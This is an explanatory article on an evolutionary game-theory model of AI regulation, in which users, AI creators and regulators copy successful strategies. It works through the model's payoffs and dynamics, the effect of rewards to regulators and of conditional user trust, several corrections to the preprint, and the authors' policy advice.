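# An Evolutionary Game Model of User Trust and AI Regulation (Alalawi, Bova, Han and Colleagues)

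## The three populations, their payoffs and how behaviour spreads

*Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), by Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, presents a mathematical model of AI governance with three kinds of player: users, who adopt AI systems or refuse them; creators, who build those systems safely or skimp on safety; and regulators, who enforce the safety rules or avoid the expense of doing so. Players copy others of their own kind who are doing better. The authors ask whether safe AI, real enforcement and user trust can last together under these conditions and, if not, what a government would have to change.

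Governments want creators to build trustworthy AI systems, and they want people to trust those systems enough to use them. They usually turn to regulation, but the authors say that most of the debate about which kind to use is qualitative and yields no formal predictions. Their model treats regulators, like users and creators, as players with their own interests. For instance, a government may hand enforcement to private audit firms, which have their own profits to consider. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, because the firm doing the work may not share the aims of the government that hired it.

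The paper came out of a workshop that Teesside University (2024) hosted on 12–14 March 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, funded it. According to Teesside University's record of the grant, the purpose was to look at ways of modelling AI governance, from game theory to behavioural experiments. Its eleven participants wrote the paper. Five were at Teesside, including Zainab Alalawi, the first author, and The Anh Han, who organised the workshop; the rest came from St Andrews, Birmingham, Brussels, Edinburgh Napier and Bologna. Alalawi and colleagues posted the preprint on the workshop's last day. The peer-reviewed version, *Trust AI regulation?* (2025), went online in *Applied Mathematics and Computation* on 15 July 2025, in a volume dated January 2026. Its abstract reports the same findings in nearly the same words. The equations and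 numbers below come from the preprint.

### Copying what pays

Game theory studies situations in which one party's gain depends on what other parties choose. Classical game theory assumes that every player knows the whole game and works out the best reply to everyone else. Evolutionary game theory doesn't assume that players reason this way. Biologists use it to study animals, among which a behaviour becomes more common if it leads to more offspring. Among people and firms, behaviour spreads by imitation instead of inheritance. For example, a creator sees that a rival who skips safety tests is making more money, and skips them too. In *Paradigm shifts and the interplay between state, business and civil sectors*, Encarnação, Santos and colleagues (2016) point out that "evolution" here just means that behaviour changes over time.

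A strategy's payoff changes as behaviour spreads. Creators gain by skipping tests while no regulators check. If enough regulators start checking, that gain may disappear. Creators then gradually return to safe development, which leaves regulators with less to catch.

Alalawi and colleagues prefer this approach because it doesn't assume that players are fully rational and completely informed. That seems right for users and creators. Few people work out the equilibrium of the AI market before deciding whether to use a chatbot, but most can see what works for others. The approach fits regulators less well, since few countries have many regulators that could copy one another. It fits them best where many audit firms compete or where national authorities watch each other.

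The model draws on several earlier papers. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled a race between AI developers in which unsafe work was faster but risked a setback. Users played no part, and regulation was a fixed chance of detection. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed that governments license private regulators who compete to sell their services to AI companies, and Bova, Di Stefano and colleagues (2023), in *Both eyes open*, modelled how governments should pay those regulators. The three-population design comes from Encarnação and colleagues, who modelled the public, private and civil sectors deciding on green policies. Alalawi, Han and colleagues (2019) adapted it in *Pathways to Good Healthcare Services and Patient Satisfaction*, replacing the sectors with public health providers, private providers and patients. Patients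 in that game punished providers through negligence complaints; the authors left punishment by an institution for later work, and the AI model includes it.

### One encounter, eight outcomes

In each encounter the model draws one user, one creator and one regulator at random. The user either trusts and adopts the AI system (T) or does not (N). The creator either builds safely (C) or does not (D), and the regulator either enforces the rules (C) or does not (D). Each of the eight possible outcomes is written as three letters, in the order user, creator, regulator. For example, TDC means that the user adopted an unsafe system and the regulator enforced the rules.

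Adoption benefits all three populations, at least when the system is safe. The user gains b_U, the creator gains b_P from the sale, and the regulator gains b_R in funding. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), a follow-up in which language models play the same game, gives two possible reasons why regulators earn more when people use more AI. Taxes on AI sales might pay for regulation, or governments might put more money into it as uptake grows.

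Four costs reduce these gains. Building safely costs the creator an extra c_P. Enforcing costs the regulator c_R, which covers writing the rules and developing the technology to detect unsafe systems. A punished creator loses u, and punishing costs the regulator a further v. The paper's standard values are b_U = b_P = b_R = 4, c_P = 0.5, u = 1.5 and v = 0.5. It sets c_R to 0.5 for low-cost regulation and 5 for high-cost regulation; the table uses 0.5.

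| State | User | Creator | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCC | b_U = 4 | b_P − c_P = 3.5 | b_R − c_R = 3.5 |
| TCD | b_U = 4 | b_P − c_P = 3.5 | b_R = 4 |
| TDC | εb_U = 4ε | b_P − u = 2.5 | b_R − c_R − v = 3 |
| TDD | εb_U = 4ε | b_P = 4 | b_R = 4 |
| NCC | 0 | −c_P = −0.5 | −c_R = −0.5 |
| NCD | 0 | −c_P = −0.5 | 0 |
| NDC | 0 | 0 | −c_R = −0.5 |
| NDD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row, TCC, is the outcome a government would want. The user gets the full benefit of 4. The creator earns 4 from the sale and spends 0.5 on safety, which leaves 3.5. The regulator receives 4 in funding and spends 0.5 on enforcement, which also leaves 3.5. There is nobody to punish, so u and v don't affect these payoffs.

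If the creator defects instead, the outcome is TDC. The creator saves 0.5 but loses 1.5 to the punishment, ending with 2.5, one less than an honest competitor. Enforcement takes 0.5 from the regulator's payoff and punishment takes another 0.5, leaving 3. A regulator who catches an offender therefore earns less than one who finds nothing wrong. The user still has the unsafe system, because punishment in this model neither compensates users nor takes the product off the market.

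The table contains several implicit assumptions. An enforcing regulator catches every unsafe creator whose system a user adopts, whereas detection was probabilistic in the race model of Han and colleagues. A creator is not punished for an unsafe system that nobody adopts (NDC), but still loses money on a safe one that nobody adopts (NCC and NCD). The regulator receives the same funding whether or not the AI is safe.

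The numbers are assumed rather than measured. The benefit of 4 also appears in the earlier race model, as do the population size and imitation strength used below. The punishment, which costs 0.5 to impose and reduces the offender's payoff by 1.5, matches the one in the health-care game. The relative sizes of the quantities are therefore what matter in the results (here the punishment exceeds the cost of safety, u > c_P), and there is little point in reading the values as estimates of anything in the AI industry.

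### When unsafe AI is still worth using

The risk factor, ε, is the fraction of the normal benefit that a user gets from an unsafe system. Its maximum is 1, where safety makes no difference to the user, and it has no lower limit. The name is a little confusing because a higher ε means less risk, and the authors also call it an inverse risk factor.

If ε = 0.5, an unsafe system gives the user 2 instead of 4. An example might be a writing assistant that sometimes invents a reference but saves time overall. Users would prefer the safe version, but even the unsafe one is better than the 0 they get by refusing, so they adopt the system regardless of what creators and regulators do.

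With ε = −0.5, the unsafe system gives the user a payoff of −2, as might a diagnostic tool that misses serious illness often enough to do net harm. If y is the share of creators who build safely, a trusting user's average payoff is b_U(y + ε(1 − y)). At this value of ε, it is positive only when more than a third of creators are safe. That threshold rises as the unsafe system becomes more harmful.

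### Very large populations

The authors analyse the game in two ways. The first, replicator dynamics, treats each population as infinitely large, so that chance averages out and behaviour follows smooth equations. Let x be the share of users who trust, y the share of creators who build safely and z the share of regulators who enforce. To find what a strategy earns on average, weight its payoffs by how often each combination of opponents turns up. A user meets a safe creator and an enforcing regulator with probability yz, an unsafe creator and an enforcing regulator with probability (1 − y)z, and so on. (The preprint's general formula for the regulators has a slip in its second term, which should contain (1 − x)y and not (1 − x)z. The equations that follow from it are correct.)

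A strategy then grows in proportion to how far its earnings exceed its population's average. With only two strategies this becomes, for users,

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_T − f_N),

where f_T and f_N are the average payoffs of trusting and not trusting. The sign of the bracket on the right decides the direction of change. The factor x(1 − x) makes change fastest when the population is evenly split and brings it to a halt when everyone behaves alike, because then there is nobody different to copy. The equations for y and z have the same form.

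For users, f_T − f_N is the expression above, b_U(y + ε(1 − y)), which doesn't contain z. So in the baseline game users respond to enforcement only through its effect on creators, and conditional trust changes this.

For creators, the advantage of building safely is uxz − c_P. Safety costs c_P every time, but it avoids the punishment u only when a user adopts and a regulator enforces, which happens in a fraction xz of encounters. With u = 1.5 and c_P = 0.5, safe building spreads only if xz is above one third. This requires more than a third of regulators to enforce when every user adopts, and more than two thirds when half do. If fewer than a third of users adopt, safe building cannot spread even if every regulator enforces, because creators make too few sales for the expected punishment to exceed the cost of safety. In the baseline game, the corresponding advantage for regulators is always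 negative, so enforcement collapses.

An equilibrium is a mix of behaviour at which all three shares stop changing. It is stable if the populations return to it after a small disturbance. The eight uniform states, in which everyone within each population does the same thing, are always equilibria. A uniform state is stable if a few players who switched behaviour would earn less than the rest of their population, whichever population they were in. It is unstable if switchers would earn more in any of the three. With the standard numbers, TDC is unstable because a creator who switched to safety would earn 3.5 instead of 2.5.

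### Populations of a hundred

Real populations are finite, and in finite populations luck matters. The second method gives each population 100 members. At each step a random player compares its payoff with that of another random member of the same population and copies the other with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))),

where f_A is the player's own payoff and f_B the other's. Physicists know this S-shaped curve as the Fermi function. The parameter β sets how much payoffs matter: at β = 0 copying is a coin toss, and at very large β players almost always copy the better earner and almost never the worse. The paper uses β = 0.1, which is weak. A player who would gain one unit by copying does so with probability 52.5%, and one who would lose a unit still does so 47.5% of the time.

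Copying alone eventually makes each population uniform, after which copying can't change it. So the authors add mutation, in which a player occasionally tries the other strategy at random. They assume mutations are rare enough that each new strategy either dies out or takes over before the next mutation occurs. The probability that it takes over is its fixation probability.

In most evolutionary games this probability is a messy sum, because a strategy's payoff changes as it spreads. Here it doesn't. A creator never plays against another creator, only against a user and a regulator, so if those two populations hold still, the advantage of switching is the same for the first creator who switches as for the ninety-ninth. Call this advantage Δ and the population size N. At every stage the odds of losing a follower against gaining one are e^(−βΔ), the preprint's sum turns into a geometric series,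 and the fixation probability is

(1 − e^(−βΔ))/(1 − e^(−NβΔ)).

As Δ approaches zero, the formula approaches 1/N, or 1%, the probability of taking over by luck alone. A creator who turns safe in TDC has Δ = 1 and a 9.5% chance of taking over. An unsafe newcomer among safe creators under full enforcement has Δ = −1 and takes over about five times in a million. A single act of copying favours the strategy with the higher payoff by only 52.5% to 47.5%, but this bias compounds over a hundred players, making the first takeover roughly 20,000 times as likely as the second.

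The system can leave a uniform state through a change in any one of the three populations, and the model gives each change a probability of one third times the relevant fixation probability. In TDC with ε = 0.5, a user who refuses would lose 2 units, so a change in the user population is very unlikely. A creator who turns safe gains 1, and a regulator who stops enforcing also gains 1 by avoiding c_R and v. With each new mutant, the system therefore has a 3.2% chance of moving to TCC, an equal chance of moving to TDD, and a 94% chance of staying in TDC. Repeating this calculation for all eight states gives a table of transition probabilities, which determines the share of time the system spends in each state over the long run, wherever it began.

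Encarnação and colleagues checked this shortcut against full simulations of their own three-sector game, with more frequent mutation, and found that it predicted the routes between states well. But where it predicted endless cycling, the simulated cycles died down into stable mixtures of behaviour.

Alalawi and colleagues report all their finite-population results as the share of time the system spends in each uniform state. A figure of 60% for TCC would mean that every user trusts, every creator builds safely and every regulator enforces for 60% of the time. For the other 40%, the system would be in some other uniform state, possibly one with no safety at all.

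## Why regulators stop enforcing, and what rewarding them changes

In the baseline game a regulator always earns more by not enforcing, whatever users and creators do. To see why, compare states that differ only in the regulator's choice. An enforcing regulator in TCC earns c_R less than one who cuts corners in TCD, and the gap is the same whenever the user refuses the AI. In TDC the regulator also has to punish the creator, so the loss relative to TDD is c_R + v. Trusting users meet unsafe creators in a fraction x(1 − y) of encounters, so the average advantage of enforcing is

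−c_R − x(1 − y)v.

This is negative for every possible mix of behaviour. With the low-cost numbers, it runs from −0.5, when there is nobody to punish, to −1, when every user has adopted an unsafe system and users need enforcement most.

The regulators' funding, b_R, cancels out of that expression because a regulator who cuts corners receives as much of it as one who enforces. Alalawi and colleagues conclude that safe AI and user trust can't last together if nobody can tell the two kinds of regulator apart.

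A larger fine, u, makes creators more careful for a given level of enforcement, but it only delays the point at which safety stops being worthwhile for them. If all users trust, raising u from 1.5 to 15 means that only one regulator in thirty has to enforce to make safety worthwhile, instead of one in three. The share of regulators who enforce keeps shrinking towards zero, though, and eventually drops below one in thirty too.

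Once regulators stop enforcing, creators save c_P by dropping safety, and the outcome depends on the sign of the risk factor ε. If ε > 0, users still prefer unsafe AI to none, and the populations end in TDD. If ε < 0, users refuse AI, and the populations end in NDD. Both states are stable. In TDD, for example, a user who refused would lose 4ε, a creator who switched to safe AI would lose 0.5, and a regulator who started enforcing would lose 1.

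When ε < 0, the model has one other equilibrium, in which every regulator enforces but only some users trust and only some creators build safely. At ε = −0.5, a third of users trust and a third of creators build safely. This equilibrium doesn't last, because a regulator who stops enforcing gains about 0.6 and other regulators copy the change.

Populations of a hundred behave in much the same way. Based on the finite model's transition probabilities, the system spends about 99% of its time in TDD when ε = 0.5 and about 98% in NDD when ε = −0.5.

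### Paying regulators for each catch

The first remedy is a payment, b_fo, from the government to an enforcing regulator who catches an unsafe creator, provided that a user has adopted the system. This changes only the regulator's payoff in TDC. The advantage of enforcing becomes

−c_R + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v).

When every user trusts and every creator is unsafe, x(1 − y) = 1, and a regulator does better by enforcing if b_fo > v + c_R, that is, if the reward exceeds the combined cost of enforcing and punishing. With low-cost regulation, any reward above 1 is enough. With high-cost regulation (c_R = 5), the reward has to exceed 5.5, which is more than the 4 that the regulator receives in funding. Alalawi and colleagues find that defection remains the main outcome at this higher cost, even as they raise the reward.

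When every creator is safe, 1 − y = 0, so the regulator receives no reward but still bears the enforcement cost c_R. A police force funded by speeding tickets would have the same problem if nobody sped. TCC, the state a government wants, is therefore unstable under any reward of this kind, however large.

The payment also lets regulators profit from violations. With b_fo = 2, an enforcing regulator earns 5 when the creator is unsafe and 3.5 when the creator is safe. Regulators in the model can't exploit this because they only choose whether to enforce, but a real audit firm might find ways to keep violations going.

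### How the cycle works

If the reward is large enough and users keep trusting, behaviour moves in a cycle. The payoffs below use b_fo = 2 and v = 0.5, with the other parameters at their standard low-cost values.

1. In TDD nobody enforces and nobody is safe. A regulator who starts enforcing earns 5 instead of 4, and others copy.
2. This leads to TDC, where unsafe creators pay the fine. A creator who turns safe earns 3.5 instead of 2.5.
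3. Safe building spreads until the system reaches TCC. There is nobody left to catch, so a regulator who stops enforcing earns 4 instead of 3.5.
4. In TCD no regulator is checking. A creator who drops safety earns 4 instead of 3.5, and the system returns to TDD.

Alalawi and colleagues solved the equations numerically for six cases. They set b_fo − v to 1.5, which matches the numbers above, and started all three shares (x, y and z) at either 10% or 50%.

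| Risk factor | Shares start at 10% | Shares start at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | TCC, then TCD | Continuing cycle with full trust |
| ε = −0.5 | NDD | Continuing cycle with full trust |
| ε = −1 | NDD | NDD |

The top-left run can't stay in TCD, because creators there gain by dropping safety, and the authors' discussion treats it as cyclic too.

The runs that end in NDD fail because users stop trusting before enforcement has had time to work. At ε = −0.5, users do better by trusting only if more than a third of creators are safe. A run that starts at 10% is well below that threshold, so users leave. With few users, regulators earn few rewards for catching unsafe creators and creators face few fines, so both defect. A run that starts at 50% is above the threshold, and trust grows. At ε = −1 the threshold is 50%, so users who start there are at first indifferent. But creators are already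 abandoning safety, because trust and enforcement coincide in only a quarter of encounters, and building safely is worthwhile only if they coincide in a third. As the share of safe creators falls, refusing becomes the better choice for users.

The bottom-right result depends as much on the starting point as on the risk. If 90% of users initially trusted AI, 70% of creators were safe and 40% of regulators enforced, the same equations would produce a continuing cycle at ε = −1. A government that introduced rewards while people still trusted AI could therefore do much better than one that waited until they had stopped.

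### What the cycle averages out to

Alalawi and colleagues point out that setting x = 1, so that all users trust, would simplify the equations enough to explain the cycle mathematically. They then describe it in words, but the algebra is short and it gives the average level of safety. With x = 1,

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(uz − c_P)

dz/dt = z(1 − z)(−c_R + (1 − y)(b_fo − v)).

Dividing the first equation by y(1 − y) turns its left-hand side into the rate of change of ln(y/(1 − y)), the logarithm of the odds that a creator is safe. Over a full cycle y returns to its starting value, so these odds have no net change, and uz − c_P must average zero. The average share of regulators who enforce is therefore c_P/u. The same step on the second equation gives 1 − c_R/(b_fo − v) as the average share of creators who build safely. With the values used in the runs, on average a third of regulators enforce and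 two thirds of creators build safely.

Each population's average behavior depends on the other population's incentives. Doubling the fine from 1.5 to 3 cuts average enforcement from one third to one sixth and leaves average safety at two thirds. Creators fear each inspection more, so fewer inspections are enough to deter unsafe building, and regulators respond by inspecting less. Doubling the regulators' net reward, b_fo − v, doesn't change average enforcement but raises average safety to five sixths. Under this scheme, a government that wanted safer AI would do better to increase regulators' rewards than creators' fines.

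Crime researchers know this pattern from the inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), an evolutionary study of such games, explains that neither player settles on a fixed choice because, whatever the outcome, one of them would want to switch. In equilibrium, violations and inspections therefore each occur with some probability. The violation rate depends on the inspector's payoffs and not on the penalty, a result Tsebelis stated in the title of a 1990 article, *Penalty has no impact on crime*.

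The two-thirds average also implies a limit on how risky the AI can be before rewards fail. A user who always trusts receives b_U(2/3 + ε/3) on average, which is positive as long as ε > −2. If ε is below −2, an unsafe system does more than twice as much harm as a safe one does good, and the trusting cycle would leave users worse off than refusing.

Once all users trust, the quantity y²(1 − y)z(1 − z)² stays constant over time (for these payoffs), and each starting point has its own closed loop. Alalawi and colleagues call this pattern a "stable limit cycle", but the term isn't quite right because it means a single loop that draws in nearby paths. The safe share swings between about 43% and 86% if safe building and enforcement both start at 50%, and between about 7% and 99.5% if both start at 10%. The averages are the same in both cases, but the second market spends long stretches with hardly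 any safe products.

Much of this waste comes from the way regulators react. If a third of them enforced on average but the level varied, a third of creators would be unsafe on average. If the share enforcing stayed slightly above a third, safe creators would always earn more than unsafe ones, and every creator would eventually become safe. Regulators who copy whoever earns most can't hold the share there, but a single authority that plans ahead might. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) studies one far-sighted inspector facing a population of short-sighted potential offenders, and finds that the inspector does as well as one who could commit in advance to a probability of inspection. That game differs from this one in its details, but the result suggests that the cycle arises partly from modelling regulators as a population of imitators.

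### Corrections to the equilibrium analysis

The preprint's treatment of the reward model contains a few slips. They don't affect the simulations, but they would mislead anyone who reused the formulas. For ε < 0 there can be an equilibrium in which all three populations are mixed:

x* = c_R(1 − ε)/(b_fo − v), y* = ε/(ε − 1), z* = c_P(b_fo − v)/(u c_R(1 − ε)).

The preprint omits c_R from the denominator of z*. At ε = −0.5, the printed formula gives one third, but the correct value is two thirds. The preprint also states that this equilibrium requires b_fo < v, which would make x* negative. The condition should be b_fo > v. The equilibrium is unstable in any case, so the populations don't settle there.

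The other error is that the preprint lists TCD as stable when ε < 0 and c_P < u. TCD can't be stable, because a creator in that state saves c_P by dropping safety and no regulator punishes it. The preprint correctly lists TCD as unstable when ε > 0, and the sign of ε doesn't affect the creator's choice.

### Rewards and fines in populations of a hundred

Fines don't affect safety in the model with infinitely large populations, but they do in the finite model, where chance determines how long the system stays in each state. The table compares the two models, with the finite figures calculated from the transition probabilities at ε = 0.5.

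| | Enforcement, infinite | Safe building, infinite | Enforcement, 100 players | Safe building, 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (u = 1.5, b_fo − v = 1.5) | 33% | 67% | 50% | 66% |
| Fine doubled (u = 3) | 17% | 67% | 45% | 73% |
| Net reward doubled (b_fo − v = 3) | 33% | 83% | 55% | 73% |

Doubling the fine helps here because it gets the system out of TDC sooner. When one creator switches to safe development, the chance that all the others will follow rises from 9.5% to 22%. The gain is modest because the fine doesn't change how long the other three stages last.

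*Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) also restores a role for penalties, through a somewhat different mechanism. In its model, chance eventually pushes a finite population to a state where everyone behaves alike, and high penalties make crime more likely to die out. Light penalties also suppress crime, and the risk of crime is greatest when penalties are intermediate.

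In finite populations, however, Alalawi and colleagues find that no trust evolves under rewards alone if unsafe AI does net harm (ε < 0). The cycle passes through stages in which every creator is unsafe, and users tend to quit at those stages. The populations then fall into NDD, where regulators have no adopted systems to inspect and so can't earn rewards.

When ε > 0, Alalawi and colleagues find that raising the reward moves the system from TDD to a mixture of TCC, TCD and TDC. With the standard parameter values, the system then spends about 33% of its time in TCC. A larger reward shortens the time spent in TDD, but it can't prevent regulators from ceasing to enforce in TCC or creators from becoming unsafe in TCD. Even an unlimited reward would raise the share of time in TCC to only about 39%. In the journal abstract, Alalawi and colleagues say that rewards produce "some level of safe development"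 if the technology is not too risky. They also call discerning users "vital". Without such users, rewards can still keep most creators safe most of the time, but they can't make full safety last.

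## How conditional trust makes enforcement pay

Rewards alone don't sustain full safety, because a regulator with no violations left to catch saves money by no longer checking. The second remedy gives that regulator a reason to keep checking. Under a strategy that Alalawi and colleagues call conditional trust, users adopt AI only if they know that the regulator enforces the rules. A hospital, for example, might buy a diagnostic tool only if the agency that regulates it has a record of testing such tools properly. Alalawi and colleagues assume that regulators' reputations are public before each encounter, and they let users choose only between conditional trust and refusing AI.

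In the state codes, T now means that the user trusts conditionally, so TDD describes a user who would adopt AI under a better regulator but does not adopt it under this one.

### What a lax regulator loses

Only the two states that combine a trusting user with a lax regulator have new payoffs. The table shows them with the standard values.

| State | User | Creator | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
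| TCD, unconditional trust | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| TCD, conditional trust | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| TDD, unconditional trust | 4ε | 4 | 4 |
| TDD, conditional trust | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A lax regulator loses b_R, the funding that comes with adoption. The creator also loses the sale, b_P, and a safe creator still pays for the safety work. The payoffs under an enforcing regulator are the same as in the reward model.

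For regulators, the average advantage of enforcing is now

−c_R + b_R x + (b_fo − v)x(1 − y).

Only the middle term is new. A fraction x of users trust conditionally, and the regulator earns b_R from each of them only if it enforces. When every user trusts and every creator is safe, the last term is zero and the advantage of enforcing is b_R − c_R. With low-cost regulation this is 3.5, compared with −0.5 under unconditional trust.

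For users, the advantage of conditional trust over refusal is

b_U z(y + ε(1 − y)).

This is the earlier expression multiplied by z, the share of regulators who enforce. If nobody enforces, conditional users and refusers both get 0. If some regulators enforce, conditional users can still be harmed, because they check the regulator and not the creator.

For creators, the advantage of building safely is still uxz − c_P. They now lose sales under lax regulators, but safe and unsafe creators lose the same sale, so the loss cancels out. Conditional trust makes creators safer only indirectly, by keeping regulators at work fining the unsafe ones.

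### When full safety lasts

Alalawi and colleagues leave out the stability analysis for this model because they say it resembles the one for rewards. The method is similar, but the result is the opposite, so the analysis is worked through below, though it is not in their paper.

Start in TCC and let one player at a time switch. A user who refuses AI loses b_U. A creator who drops safety saves c_P and pays the fine u. A regulator who stops enforcing saves c_R and loses b_R. The populations return to TCC if all three of these players end up worse off, and the first always does. TCC is therefore stable exactly when

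u > c_P and b_R > c_R.

The reward b_fo doesn't appear, because in TCC regulators have nobody to catch. Neither does ε, because there are no unsafe systems to harm anyone. Full safety can therefore last without the government paying regulators for catches, even for a technology whose unsafe version would be disastrous.

The second condition also makes a claim in the journal abstract more precise. Alalawi and colleagues say there that conditional trust works "provided that the cost of implementing regulations is not too high". In the model, "too high" means higher than the funding a regulator gets from adoption. The simulations use only two enforcement costs, 0.5 and 5, which lie on either side of b_R = 4, so they show that cost matters but can't show where the threshold is.

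Suppose that everyone is in TCC in populations of 100, c_R = 0.5, and one regulator stops enforcing. By the fixation formula, the chance that all the other regulators eventually do the same is about 0.049 under unconditional trust, but about 3 × 10^−16 under conditional trust. Alalawi and colleagues' transition diagrams show the same reversal. Under conditional trust, the arrow from TCC to TCD changes direction, which breaks the cycle.

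Safety is now most likely to break down among creators. If one creator drops safety, that strategy still has about a five-in-a-million chance of taking over, which is vastly higher than the chance for a lax regulator's strategy.

In finite populations, the threshold at c_R = b_R is also gradual. With c_R = 3.9, just inside the stable range, a lax regulator takes over about 0.6% of the time. At c_R = 3, the probability falls to five in a million. A regulator whose funding barely covers its costs would therefore be only weakly committed to enforcing.

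### Getting out of NDD

TCC's stability doesn't mean that a market without trust can reach it. In NDD no regulator enforces, so a user who switches to conditional trust neither gains nor loses. Users could therefore drift into conditional trust without any incentive to adopt it, for example if a few people started to read audit reports out of curiosity.

Once enough of them have done so, regulators have a reason to act. When all creators are unsafe, enforcement pays if the share of conditional users exceeds

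c_R/(b_R + b_fo − v).

With low-cost regulation and no reward, this is 0.5/3.5, or one seventh. A reward of 2 would lower it to one eleventh. Rewards therefore make TCC easier to reach, though they don't affect whether it lasts. At costs between 3.5 and 4, TCC is stable, but enforcement can't spread among unsafe creators without a reward. In that range, a government could in principle pay the reward during the transition and would then have no more rewards to pay.

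When enforcement first spreads, creators still build unsafe systems, so conditional users start adopting them. If ε > 0, adoption still benefits these users and they stay. If ε < 0, adoption hurts them and refusing AI becomes the better choice, so creators have to start building safe systems before users give up.

In the finite model, the population can leave TDC through creators turning safe or users refusing AI, depending on which spreads first. A creator who turns safe there gains 1, whatever ε is. A user who refuses AI avoids a loss of 4 if ε = −1 and of 20 if ε = −5, so other users copy the refusal much more readily as unsafe AI becomes more harmful. The table compares the two changes for three values of ε, with low-cost regulation and no reward. Its figures are calculated from the model's transition probabilities, not taken from the paper.

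| ε | Chance that creators turn safe before users leave TDC | Average wait from NDD to TCC, in new mutants | Long-run share of time in TCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost 100% | 350 | Over 99.9% |
| −0.5 | 34% | 1,100 | 99.9% |
| −5 | 10% | 3,500 | 99.5% |

If the users leave, enforcement collapses and the system falls back into NDD, where it stays until another favorable drift. A strongly negative ε therefore delays safety but doesn't prevent it. The long-run shares stay close to 100% because TCC, once reached, lasts for hundreds of thousands of mutants on average, while reaching it takes only a few thousand. A government would probably care more about the delay than about the long-run share, because people get hurt during the early failures.

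These results agree with what Alalawi and colleagues report for low-cost regulation. They find that conditional trust leads to full trust, safe building and enforcement at every level of reward, whether ε is positive or negative.

Very large populations need a better starting point, because chance can't help trust spread. When ε < 0, if fewer than a third of users trust and too few creators are safe for users to benefit from trusting, both shares can only fall. One set of runs in Alalawi and colleagues' appendix uses a generous net reward, b_fo − v = 5. With those settings and ε = −0.5, the equations lead to TCC if the shares of trusting users, safe creators and enforcing regulators all start at 50%. If they all start at 10%, trust dies out, even though regulators at first gain by enforcing.

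In the finite model, conditional trust solves the problem in both risk regimes, because chance eventually moves the populations out of a bad state. In the infinite model, it does so only if the populations start from a good enough state.

### When enforcement costs more than it brings in

With c_R = 5, a regulator in TCC receives 4 in funding and spends 5 on enforcement, a net loss of 1. It would do better to stop enforcing, even though it would then lose its users and earn nothing. TCC is therefore no longer stable, even with conditional trust.

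When all users are conditional and all creators unsafe, regulators gain by enforcing if the reward b_fo exceeds c_R + v − b_R, which is 1.5. This threshold is much lower than the 5.5 needed under unconditional trust because the funding from adoption covers most of the cost. Above it, the populations cycle through the same four states as under rewards alone. Regulators still stop enforcing in TCC, now because they lose less in funding than they save in costs, and nobody adopts AI again until enforcement returns.

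Alalawi and colleagues also find this cycle, but only when the reward is high enough. The cycle is a poor substitute for stable safety. Based on the transition probabilities, the system spends about 15% of its time in TCC when ε = 0.5 and b_fo = 3, and an unlimited reward would raise that to only about 18%.

If ε < 0, trust, regulation and safety rarely emerge at this cost, although Alalawi and colleagues report that they never do. In the same calculation with ε = −0.5 and b_fo = 3, the system spends 77% of its time in NDD and less than 4% in TCC.

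In its account of these results, the preprint introduces the expensive case as "the regime of low risk ε < 0", but a few lines later it uses ε < 0 for high risk. The later use is correct, so the first should read ε > 0.

Conditional trust can leave users, creators and regulators all worse off when AI is unsafe but still worth using. With ε = 0.5, expensive regulation and no reward, unconditional trust leads the populations to settle in TDD, where every user adopts the unsafe system and gets 2, while creators and regulators each get 4. Under conditional trust, regulation is too expensive for any regulator to enforce, so nobody adopts the system and all three groups get 0.

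Rewards reduce this loss but don't eliminate it. With b_fo = 3, conditional users adopt AI about 30% of the time and get an average payoff of about 0.9. Even an unlimited reward would raise that average to only about 1.1, still well short of 2.

Conditional trust lowers adoption here because users are waiting for enforcement that would lose the regulator money. Alalawi and colleagues recognise that adoption falls, but their explanation, that regulators "restrict access to AI, deeming it unsafe", is not quite right. Regulators in the model cannot restrict access and do not judge products.

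The word "vital" in the paper's title fits discerning users when enforcement is affordable, because they make full safety last. When enforcement isn't affordable, their caution protects them from harmful AI but also keeps them from using AI that would have done them some good.

### The advice to governments

Alalawi and colleagues base their policy advice on their findings that expensive regulation hinders trust and that users need to be able to tell which systems have been effectively regulated.

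Alalawi and colleagues point out that testing the most advanced AI systems requires expensive computing hardware and scarce experts, whom AI companies are also trying to hire. They recommend that governments build their own capacity to assess large AI systems, citing the UK's investment in its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They also recommend subsidising organisations that show promise in making regulation more effective.

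Both recommendations depend on the condition b_R > c_R. In the model, when c_R = 5, a subsidy would have to cover more than 1 of the 5 to make TCC stable, and more than 1.5 to let enforcement spread among unsafe creators without a reward.

The subsidy also has to pay for the testing itself. A general grant that an evaluator receives whether or not it tests anything would cancel out of the comparison between enforcing and not enforcing, just as b_R did in the baseline game. Alalawi, Bova, Han and colleagues also suggest studying a rule that would make AI companies pay for the evaluations that governments consider essential, which would lower c_R without using public funds.

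One of Alalawi and colleagues' takeaways about capacity is that regulators should be good at identifying unsafe creators. That is surely sensible, but detection in the model is already perfect, so the results can't show how much improving detection would help.

The recommendations about information depend on conditional trust. Alalawi, Bova, Han and colleagues want governments to register AI models so that users can see which evaluation belongs to which system. Without a register, users can learn little about a particular product from the regulator's good reputation. The researchers also propose that evaluators preregister their tests, by publishing their planned experiments in advance, and later explain how they dealt with anything unexpected. An evaluator that skimped on its tests would then find it harder to appear careful.

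Academics and commentators could also help by telling the public which regulators are effective. Alalawi and colleagues suggest adding them to the model as a fourth population. They say that large companies that buy AI and serve many users of their own especially need reliable impressions of regulators. These buyers seem the most realistic conditional users, since a bank, unlike most people choosing a chatbot, can assign staff to compare auditors.

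The model gives much less support to some of the other proposals in the same discussion, such as monitoring the size of training runs, controlling computing hardware and creating international institutions. These may be good ideas, and cheaper monitoring would presumably lower c_R, but the model doesn't include hardware or countries. The case for these measures comes from other policy papers that the authors cite.

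## What the result assumes, and what later models and simulations found

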